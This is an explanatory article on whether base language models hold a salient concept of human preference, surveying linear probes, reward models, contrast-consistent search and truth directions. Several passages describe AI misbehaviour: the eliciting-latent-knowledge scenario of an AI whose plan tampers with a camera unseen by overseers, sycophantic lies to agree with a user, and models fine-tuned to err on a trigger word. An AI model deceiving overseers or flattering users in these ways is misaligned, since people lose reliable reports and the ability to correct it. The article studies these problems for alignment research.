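# Do pretrained language models hold a salient latent concept of human preference?

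## What it means for a concept to be latent and salient

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a text. Developers turn it into an assistant in two stages. During pretraining, it learns only to predict text, most of it written by people. The resulting pretrained or base model can continue a recipe or a court judgment convincingly, but it does not readily follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that comes later, including training on example answers and on people's ratings of which answers are better. The ratings may teach the model something new about what people want. Or the base model may already have a concept of what people want, since so much human writing consists of praise, complaint and advice, in which case the ratings only have to indicate that the model should use that concept.

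The difference matters in practice because people cannot reliably rate some outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code, too much for any human to check reliably for safety or for faithfulness to the request. If a base model already represents what people would want from the code, a modest set of imperfect labels might be enough to pick out that concept, and the model could then apply it to code that people can't evaluate. If it doesn't, the model has to learn the concept entirely from the ratings, including their errors.

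The pretrained model that a reward model is built on affects its values, even after training on plenty of ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten openly available reward models, which are networks that learn from ratings to score replies. Those built on Meta's Llama models leaned towards "agency" (roughly, competence and getting one's way), while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards "communion" (warmth and connection with others). The difference remained when both kinds had the same preference data and the same training, and the paper traced it to the word probabilities of the underlying models. Pretraining therefore gives a model some value biases. Whether these amount to a concept of human preference is a harder question, and it needs more careful terms than "the model knows what we want".

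### Probes, preference pairs and reward models

While a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or word piece. These lists are the model's activations, and they hold whatever the model represents about the text at that point. A linear probe is about the simplest tool for finding out what is there. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

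probability that the text has the property = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the language model, then test the probe on new examples. Because w defines a direction in activation space, researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "sentiment direction".

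Preference data mostly come in pairs. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same request and a record of which one a rater chose. A reward model, in the definition that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives, approximates human preferences by mapping a text to a single number, the reward. Developers fit it on many pairs so that chosen replies score higher, and then train the assistant towards replies that score well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

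P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every reply changes nothing. The formula also assumes that each reply has a worth of its own. It can't represent raters who mostly choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

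A linear preference probe is a very small reward model on top of a frozen network. The probe in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) is a logistic regression on the difference between the activations for the chosen and rejected replies, so its score is w·h(chosen) − w·h(rejected). With w·h as the reward r, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If such a probe predicts raters' choices, the information it uses was already in the activations. But Kirin used 32,000 labelled pairs to find one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, so accurate predictions would not show that the direction stood out before the probe was fitted.

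### Four claims that sound like one

"Latent" is the easier of the two words in the heading. A latent concept is a distinction that a model represents internally, whether or not it shows in the model's answers. "Salient" is harder, because the phrase "the model has a concept of X" can stand for at least four claims:

1. A probe trained on labelled examples can decode X from the activations.
2. The model uses X in producing its answers.
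3. A method can find X with few labels or none.
4. X wins over other concepts that would sort the same examples.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. It shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, points out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on an instruction-tuned Gemma model that was told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how heavily the probe weights them, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and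 "False" is to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. When the features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the first two effects were closer, at 12 and 8.5 per cent, so the evidence for the order of the effects is stronger than the evidence for their size. Still, much of what this probe reads has little to do with the model's answers.

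*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes could recover hardly any information about the count from them. A concept can also be latent in a model whose answers contradict it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, yet linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer.

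A concept is salient if someone could find it without already having good labels for it, which neither decoding nor use establishes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) calls truth salient in this sense. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels, could often find truth with little data, and so could a search for the direction along which suitably prepared activations vary most.

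Without labels, though, a method may find a different concept from the one its user wants. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to sort the reviews into positive and negative. Three unsupervised methods did this with high accuracy until a random word was added to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Accuracy on sentiment then fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Two of the methods now sorted the reviews by random word, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its random starting points. A probe trained with sentiment labels still worked well, so sentiment remained decodable, but it was no longer the most salient concept. A plot of the activations showed both groupings, with the one by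 random word more prominent.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that real film reviews don't end with "Shed". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a rival concept that does occur in real data. They used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and for political stance, with no correlation between the two labels. They tested unsupervised methods and methods that learn from labels on an easier task. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the output of every method agreed better with stance than with correctness. Even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the output of nearly every method still agreed better with stance. The only exceptions were some combinations of many probes.

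A salient concept, then, is one that a method can find with few or no labels and in preference to rival concepts. Salience is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the examples and the wording of the prompt as much as on the model. There is no settled way to measure it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues suggest comparing a linear probe with retraining the whole model. On their language tasks, the probe scored 72 per cent and the retrained model 82. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's flawed labels, a probe trained on correct labels rose to 78. This is encouraging because the flawed labels had made the right concept easier to read. But the measure would not have revealed the problem in the film-review case, where a linear probe could read both sentiment and the random word. It is closer to a measure of decodability, and their paper lists a good definition of salience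 among its open questions.

### Whose preference, and preference for what

The term "human preference" also needs clarifying. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) prints a pair of replies from Alpaca, a dataset of requests and replies. The user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. One reply says the puzzle is done and attached. The other explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a nine-by-nine grid and starts to describe how to fill them in. Neither reply, as printed, contains a puzzle.

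Each label in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of preference pairs from Anthropic, records one person's choice between two replies. A hurried rater might well pick the attachment, which is short and cheerful and looks complete. Another might have reasons that nobody could guess. Wen and colleagues built a test around an imaginary rater of this second kind, who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a dataset so that the labels fit together, and on these poems it did no better than guessing. The word "sun" is easy to detect, but it has nothing to do with what the model represents as a good poem.

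Predicting the majority's choice is different from predicting an individual rater's choice. Suppose that seven raters in ten would pick the sudoku explanation. A predictor that always picks it will match the majority every time but individual raters only 70 per cent of the time. No predictor can exceed that 70 per cent, called the noise ceiling, unless it knows who is rating. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the gold labels, the labels that an experiment treats as correct, were chosen. Wen and colleagues use both targets in one experiment. Their human labels for training on Alpaca come from one annotator per pair, while their gold labels for testing are a majority vote of four.

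Preference can also be a description in words. In the Alpaca task, the base model has to judge whether one reply is "more helpful and harmless" than the other. That is hard to judge for the sudoku pair, since neither reply helps much and neither does obvious harm. When the same researchers trained an assistant on a version of Anthropic's Claude, they used the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest". Adding "honest" could settle which sudoku reply is better, because announcing an attachment that does not exist is dishonest.

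By "human preference", people may also mean moral judgment, which can differ from what a user wants. Falsely claiming to have done the work is arguably wrong, because it is a small lie even if the user never minds. The sudoku explanation breaks no moral rule, though it may be useless to someone who wanted a puzzle. Researchers treat moral judgment and preference as separate tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* studies moral judgment on its own, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* covers ethics in its language benchmarks, separately from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

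What people would want if informed depends on whether there is a file, which can't be determined from the text of the replies. If there is one and it holds a decent puzzle, the reply with the attachment is better by almost any standard, and the accusation that it lied is wrong. If there is no file, the hurried rater was fooled and would probably reverse the choice.

When each of the five senses favors one of two replies, at least three must favor the same one. A probe for one sense will therefore often look like a good probe for the others. A proxy feature may too, meaning a different property, such as length or social approval, that sorts the examples much as the target does. Experiments can distinguish these senses or features only by using pairs on which they disagree, and most datasets do not identify those pairs.

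### Where the question comes from

This line of research began with the gap between what raters see and what they would want if informed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. It chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some actions lead to a video of a safe diamond only because somebody has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video, but the people who approve the plan never learn of it. They called the task of training a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". Eliciting here means getting a model to use or report what it already represents, rather than teaching it something new, and unsupervised elicitation does this without human labels. The Alignment Research Center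 (ARC), which published the report, described the core problem in its announcement as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training on questions that people can answer may not achieve this, because a model that only reports what a human would believe would do equally well in that training.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses straightforward facts, such as whether a camera shows what is happening in a room. Once people know such a fact, they can do the evaluating themselves. A latent concept of preference would require more, because the model would also have to represent the evaluation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that strong pretrained models should already have good representations of the tasks that matter for alignment. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so a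 weak supervisor would only have to elicit this. They tested the idea by training strong base models on labels from much weaker ones. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels. The same procedure did particularly badly on the preference data for ChatGPT, and they did not establish why.

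There are three views of how a base model represents human preference. Wen and colleagues take the most hopeful one, that pretraining has already produced rich representations of helpfulness, as it has of truth, and that post-training need only elicit them. A second view is that there are many preferences and no single concept to elicit. This would fit with *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which describes preference signals as weak, noisy and subjective. The third is a suspicion that the model has a salient concept, but that it is only a proxy for preference, such as what raters are likely to say. If so, a model trained on their ratings could copy their mistakes along with their judgment.

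## How language models represent truth

Much of the confidence that base models have a latent concept of preference comes from findings about how they represent truth. If a network trained only to predict text has a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones, it may well have one for good replies too. The strength of this analogy depends on how clean that separation is, and the evidence on this has become more mixed since the first papers.

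### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question. Any feature of the activations that tracks truth should therefore take opposite values for the two answers. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do this, so searching for this pattern should find truth without anyone supplying the correct answers.

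The data consist of contrast pairs. For each question, the researcher writes one text with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", without labeling which is correct. The researcher then runs the language model on both texts and records its activations at the last word of each.

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. The last word has a large effect on the activations that is unrelated to truth. CCS removes this effect by normalisation, subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. Both groups then have the same average, and the last word alone no longer separates them.

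Next comes a linear probe on the normalised activations, which gives each text x a probability p(x) of being true. An ordinary probe would now need labels. CCS instead chooses the weights and the constant to minimise the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs. With x⁺ for the "Yes" text and x⁻ for the "No" text, they are:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

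The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything meets this condition, so the confidence loss penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to zero. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of "yes", ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and answers yes if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations consist of a single number, which is 7.2 for the "Yes" text about cats and 1.6 for the "No" text. The averages over all questions are 5.0 for "Yes" texts and 3.0 for "No" texts. Normalisation subtracts these averages, leaving 2.2 and −1.4. With a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, the logistic function turns these into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20. The table compares this probe with three others.

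| Probe | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Estimate of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Calls every text false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Weight of −1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

In the last row, reversing the weight gives the answer that cats are not mammals, yet the loss is slightly lower. This is only because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues later used a symmetrical version, under which both probes have a loss of 0.02. With either version, CCS can at best sort the answers into two groups, without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy under both ways of assigning true and false to the groups and kept the higher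 one, so their evaluation used the labels for one binary choice. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, since "A and B" is true only when both parts are.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. The averages exclude one model because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that each answer came up half the time, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The improvement of CCS over direct asking was therefore about a quarter of the probe's. For GPT-J, the only pure left-to-right text predictor among the six, CCS scored 61.7 per cent, direct asking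 56.0 and the probe 78.1.

All of these models are now long out of date, and two of the six had extra training on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper was influential less for the accuracy of CCS than for signs of a single, easily found concept. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent on the other tasks, as good as probes trained on those tasks. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the direct answers, so the prefix may simply have confused the model. Without any consistency condition, classifying by the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most reached 70.1 per cent accuracy.

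### Truth probes trained with labels

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels but made the statements as plain as possible. Their main datasets follow fixed templates: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English word, one number is larger than another. Most of these datasets have a counterpart that reverses the meaning of each statement by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". An author checked the Spanish words by hand and removed any with several good translations. The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2.

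Before fitting any probe, Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups. Those directions were chosen without labels, so the separation is evidence that truth is salient in these models. However, Marks and Tegmark had built each dataset so that little besides truth varied, which favored this result.

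Their preferred probe uses the difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ as the truth direction, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for the true and false statements. In the two larger models, this probe and two others (logistic regression and CCS) transferred well. After training on number comparisons, each classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. Knowing which of two numbers is larger doesn't help with Spanish, so it is hard to see what the probes could be using except something close to truth.

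The most obvious alternative explanation is that truth probes detect how probable a text is, which a language model must represent anyway to predict text. For the plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives to the text. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely text, and it did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The truth probes did well on those datasets, so they could not have been detecting probability alone.

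They also tested whether the models use the direction. While a model read a false statement about Spanish and prepared to label it, they added the truth direction to its activations. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled the statement "TRUE" as confidently as it would a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy in decoding a concept therefore doesn't show how well it has found what the model uses.

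This structure comes from pretraining, not from the probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The random network gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, and the pretrained one gave 1.0.

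Representing truth may help a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer toy network, which memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later separated true from false along a line. It also reports supporting evidence from pretrained models.

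### How far one truth direction reaches

Negation was the first serious test because early truth probes failed it. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" can succeed by detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together, but that association gives the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France". Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, but passed on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The researchers conclude that capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is suggestive, but a pass only required an AUROC above 0.5, which even a very poor truth detector could reach.

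Part of the trouble with negation may come from reading the wrong layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes for city statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every pair of true and false statements backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The model was in transition at layer 12, where a direction that flips under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. Bao and colleagues read their 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so their four passes out of six may understate what those models represent in slightly later layers.

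Other changes of task cause a more lasting drop in probe performance. Poulis and colleagues gave the model statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The geography is no harder than before, but the model also has to count. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so their truth was fairly readable. But a probe trained on the same task with only two cities, which a model can solve without counting, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check how well the models could answer the questions, so larger models might do better. Still, the truth signal these simple probes found covers facts the model can recall and extends only partly to answers it has to work out.

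The prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for the bare statements, and at some layers probes trained on one format failed on the other. But with the question added, probes trained on one-step and two-step arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. Asking about truth in the prompt seems to bring the truth directions of different tasks closer together.

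Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled out narrow training sets for probes as the explanation for all these failures by retraining the probe every time they changed the text. They added typos to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into Yoda's word order. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher and lost accuracy steadily as the text became less like the model's pretraining data. The same happened in all four model families, and even on exam questions that the model answered correctly. Larger models were no more robust, and possibly less so, which fits poorly with the trend that Bao and colleagues report for negation.

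By contrast, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements also worked on trivia and multiple-choice exam questions. On the exam questions, they generally beat probes trained on the exam itself. In one test, the model answered trivia questions and the researchers kept only the answers that the probe rated as true. This discarded a fifth of the answers and raised accuracy from 55 to 64 per cent, but more than a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

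*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. Models answered questions from seven datasets, and probes were trained to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge datasets also worked on the other two. The biology and mathematics probes did not transfer, and training on six datasets at once did not produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. Most of the probe directions were closer to perpendicular than to parallel. But these probes judged the model's own answers, which a probe can do partly by detecting how confident the model is or how hard the question looks. Statements written by someone else offer fewer such clues. The result is therefore better evidence about whether models represent their own mistakes in one way than about whether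 they represent facts in one way.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to reconcile the two camps. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, events in fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Factual probes even sorted ethical statements, such as those about telling a jury the truth, which suggests that the direction may cover more than factual truth. But the probes failed (AUROC around 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. So there is a direction that covers all these datasets, but training on one kind of truth doesn't reliably find it, because narrower directions fit the same examples.

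Ying and colleagues also give a reason to discount angles between probes as evidence. The activations they studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still classify the data almost identically, if they differ only along dimensions where the data hardly vary. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the data vary along it, the angle between probes predicted much better how well the probes transferred (an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary angle). So the near-right angles that Azizian and colleagues found are weaker evidence than they look, but this does not affect their finding that probes failed to transfer.

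In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, probes trained on the non-ethical statements detected lying-to-please with an AUROC of 0.74. After post-training, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. So truth is somewhat more unified before post-training, though not enough to make a good detector. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the different directions, the narrow ones raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general one slightly lowered it. The model may therefore not use the most general truth direction, even though researchers can read it.

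### Why consistency does not pick out truth

The labelled experiments support the existence of truth directions. They don't support the reasoning behind CCS, that consistency under negation is special to truth, and Farquhar and colleagues proved that it isn't. Take any way at all of sorting questions into two groups, and write h = 1 for questions in one group and h = 0 for those in the other. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its losses are:

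consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, since one of h and 1 − h is always 0

A probe that answers every question by the parity of its letters satisfies CCS perfectly. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, and its estimate of "yes" is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, where h is that parity.

The proof is this short because the loss compares only the two texts in a pair. It doesn't tie the answer about cats to the answer about dogs, or either answer to the world, so each question can be answered either way independently of the rest. For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers have zero loss, and one of them is the correct set. A second theorem extends this to probes that are not fully confident. Wherever a probe's answer differs from h's, each of its two probabilities p becomes 1 − p. For the cat question, this changes 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.10 and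 0.80, and the symmetrical loss stays at 0.02. The sign of CCS is undetermined because the same change can be made to all the questions at once.

The theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might be unable to express them and that training might never find them. Linearity is a real restriction. In their earlier experiment, each film review ended in "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same score, since both contain the word, and its consistency loss would be high. For a low loss, the probe needs a direction that is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Networks need not have such a direction for every arbitrary property. However, truth has the same form, because for film reviews it is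 high when the label "positive" goes with a favourable review and when "negative" goes with an unfavourable one. Which combination CCS finds depends on what the network represents prominently, and this has to be tested by experiment.

A more natural test inserted a person's opinion into the prompt instead of random words. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert at judging film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and then gave her verdict on each review, which was chosen at random. On Chinchilla, CCS and the two other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. On Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, a single mention of her view did not have this effect, but repeating it several times did.

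In the next experiment, Alice sorted short texts by topic. The examples in the prompt explained that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not give her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, predicted Alice's answer for texts about companies and the true topic for all others. The other two methods mostly predicted the true topic. A plot of the activations showed clusters for both the true topic and Alice's answer, so those methods may have favored the true topic by luck.

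Even without a planted distraction, the wording of the prompt changed what the methods found. On questions about common misconceptions, Chinchilla's results improved when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and not to fall for myths. That instruction should make little difference if the methods were detecting the model's latent knowledge. CCS also agreed with the direction of greatest variation far more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would, and Burns and colleagues had got 70.1 per cent accuracy from that direction. Together, these two results suggest that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss.

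Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the Alice probes may detect Alice's belief, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after her name matches the one at the end. The random-word results also varied, and on the topic dataset two of the three methods still found the right answer in Chinchilla. Their broader worry, which doesn't depend on the Alice results, is that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is as consistent under negation as the truth is. Canavan and colleagues have since found similar problems with newer methods.

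### What makes truth an easy case

The experiments above rely heavily on some advantages that truth has over preference, including objective labels. Marks and Tegmark could look up where a city is and delete a Spanish word with two good translations, so a perfect probe could have scored close to 100 per cent. If raters disagree about which of two replies is better, nobody can look up who is right, and deleting every disputed pair would remove much of what "preference" refers to.

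Negation also helps, though more in building datasets than as a condition in a loss. Adding "not" to a statement about a city reverses its truth and changes almost nothing else. Researchers used such pairs to separate truth from probability and from association, and probes trained on both versions transferred better. No comparably simple edit turns a reply that people like into one they dislike while keeping its length, tone and topic.

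Writers also tend to agree on facts. Almost everyone who writes about Paris, for example, puts it in France. If Ravfogel and colleagues are right that truth directions form because true statements tend to appear together, this agreement allows one direction to work across all the training text. With tastes, the same mechanism might instead produce a separate direction for each kind of writer, because the likes that appear together in a text are one person's. Agreement also makes truth harder to study. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they can't tell whether their direction represents what is true or what people commonly believe.

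Consistency gives truth no advantage over preference. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" exclude each other just as "yes" and "no" do, and their probabilities under the Bradley–Terry formula add up to 1 however the replies are scored, even if they are scored by length. A linear probe can read truth, and truth sometimes lies along the direction of greatest variation, but neither fact counts for much, because both were also true of the distinction between the words "Banana" and "Shed" in Chinchilla.

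## The view that preference is already there to be elicited

People often write about what they want and whether they got it, as when they thank strangers on forums, complain about hotels or mark essays. Suppose a web page contains a question about a dripping tap, two answers, and a last comment from the person who asked. The comment might begin "Thanks, that fixed it" or "As I said, it isn't the washer". To predict which, a language model needs some estimate of whether the answers helped this person. Pretraining data contains many such cases, and nobody has to label them because the reaction is part of the text.

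This is the basic case for Wen and colleagues' view that post-training need only elicit a concept of helpfulness. But the case is incomplete, because a model could predict people's reactions with thousands of unrelated rules, such as one for plumbing questions and another for hotel reviews. To be useful for training an assistant, the concept has to apply to replies unlike any that people have already reacted to. So the view also needs a reason to think that learning to predict text produces a simple, general concept.

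### The natural abstraction argument

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, offered such a reason in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The argument begins with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including what they praise, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree". So accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee a usable concept.

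Real neural networks, however, do have simple representations of trees, sometimes a single neuron or a single direction in the activations. Wentworth attributes this to their limited capacity. A network can't represent every molecule, so it keeps the summaries that help to predict things elsewhere. Random noise drowns out the effects of a cell's exact position inside a tree, so that position doesn't help to predict anything far away, but the presence of the tree does. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about an object that matters at a distance, more or less regardless of what counts as distant. Different learners should converge on such concepts. For example, both people and image networks seem to have a concept of a tree, and neither seems to have a concept of "a head or a thumb, but no other body part".

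Wentworth argues that human values can be a natural abstraction even if they are a jumble of evolutionary accidents, because trees are also such a jumble and "tree" is a natural abstraction. In this view, people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people will include their values. Wentworth gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

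Wentworth later explained that this figure referred to the things people care about, and was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction. The distinction matters because a choice between two replies often depends on how people weigh qualities such as accuracy, kindness and brevity against each other. A model might have a clear concept of each quality but no clear concept of that weighing.

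The second step of the argument is about how training would find the concept. Ratings are only a proxy for what people value. Wentworth hoped they would be noisy enough that a network wouldn't learn the raters' quirks, but accurate enough to indicate values. The easiest way to predict the ratings would then be to use the network's existing representation of values. Wentworth acknowledged that there might be no level of noise that meets both conditions, and gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working even if the simple representation exists. Wentworth was therefore much more confident that base models would have the concept than that ordinary training would use it.

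### Can next-word probabilities serve as a reward?

Some researchers go further and argue that every base model already contains a general reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof of this "endogenous reward". It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what an agent wants from what it does. The starting assumption is that the agent, in situation x, makes choice y with a probability that rises with the value Q of that choice:

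π(y | x) ∝ exp(Q(x, y) / τ)

Here τ measures how random the agent's choices are. Taking logarithms gives Q(x, y) = τ log π(y | x) plus a term that doesn't depend on y. If the agent is a writer and each choice is the next word, a language model's log probabilities show how much each word was worth to the writer, and we can calculate a reward from them.

The algebra is sound, but the proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. Web text also includes spam, insults and bad advice, and a writer's aims may differ from what a reader wants. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes another problem, which arises even when the probabilities come from a model fine-tuned on high-quality writing. If the reward for a word is its log probability, the best strategy at each step is to choose the most probable word. For example, if the model gives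 "nice" a probability of 0.3 and "luminous" 0.01, their rewards are −1.2 and −4.6, however well "luminous" suits the sentence. Training on this reward pushes a model towards trivial text, because the reward favours common wording regardless of quality.

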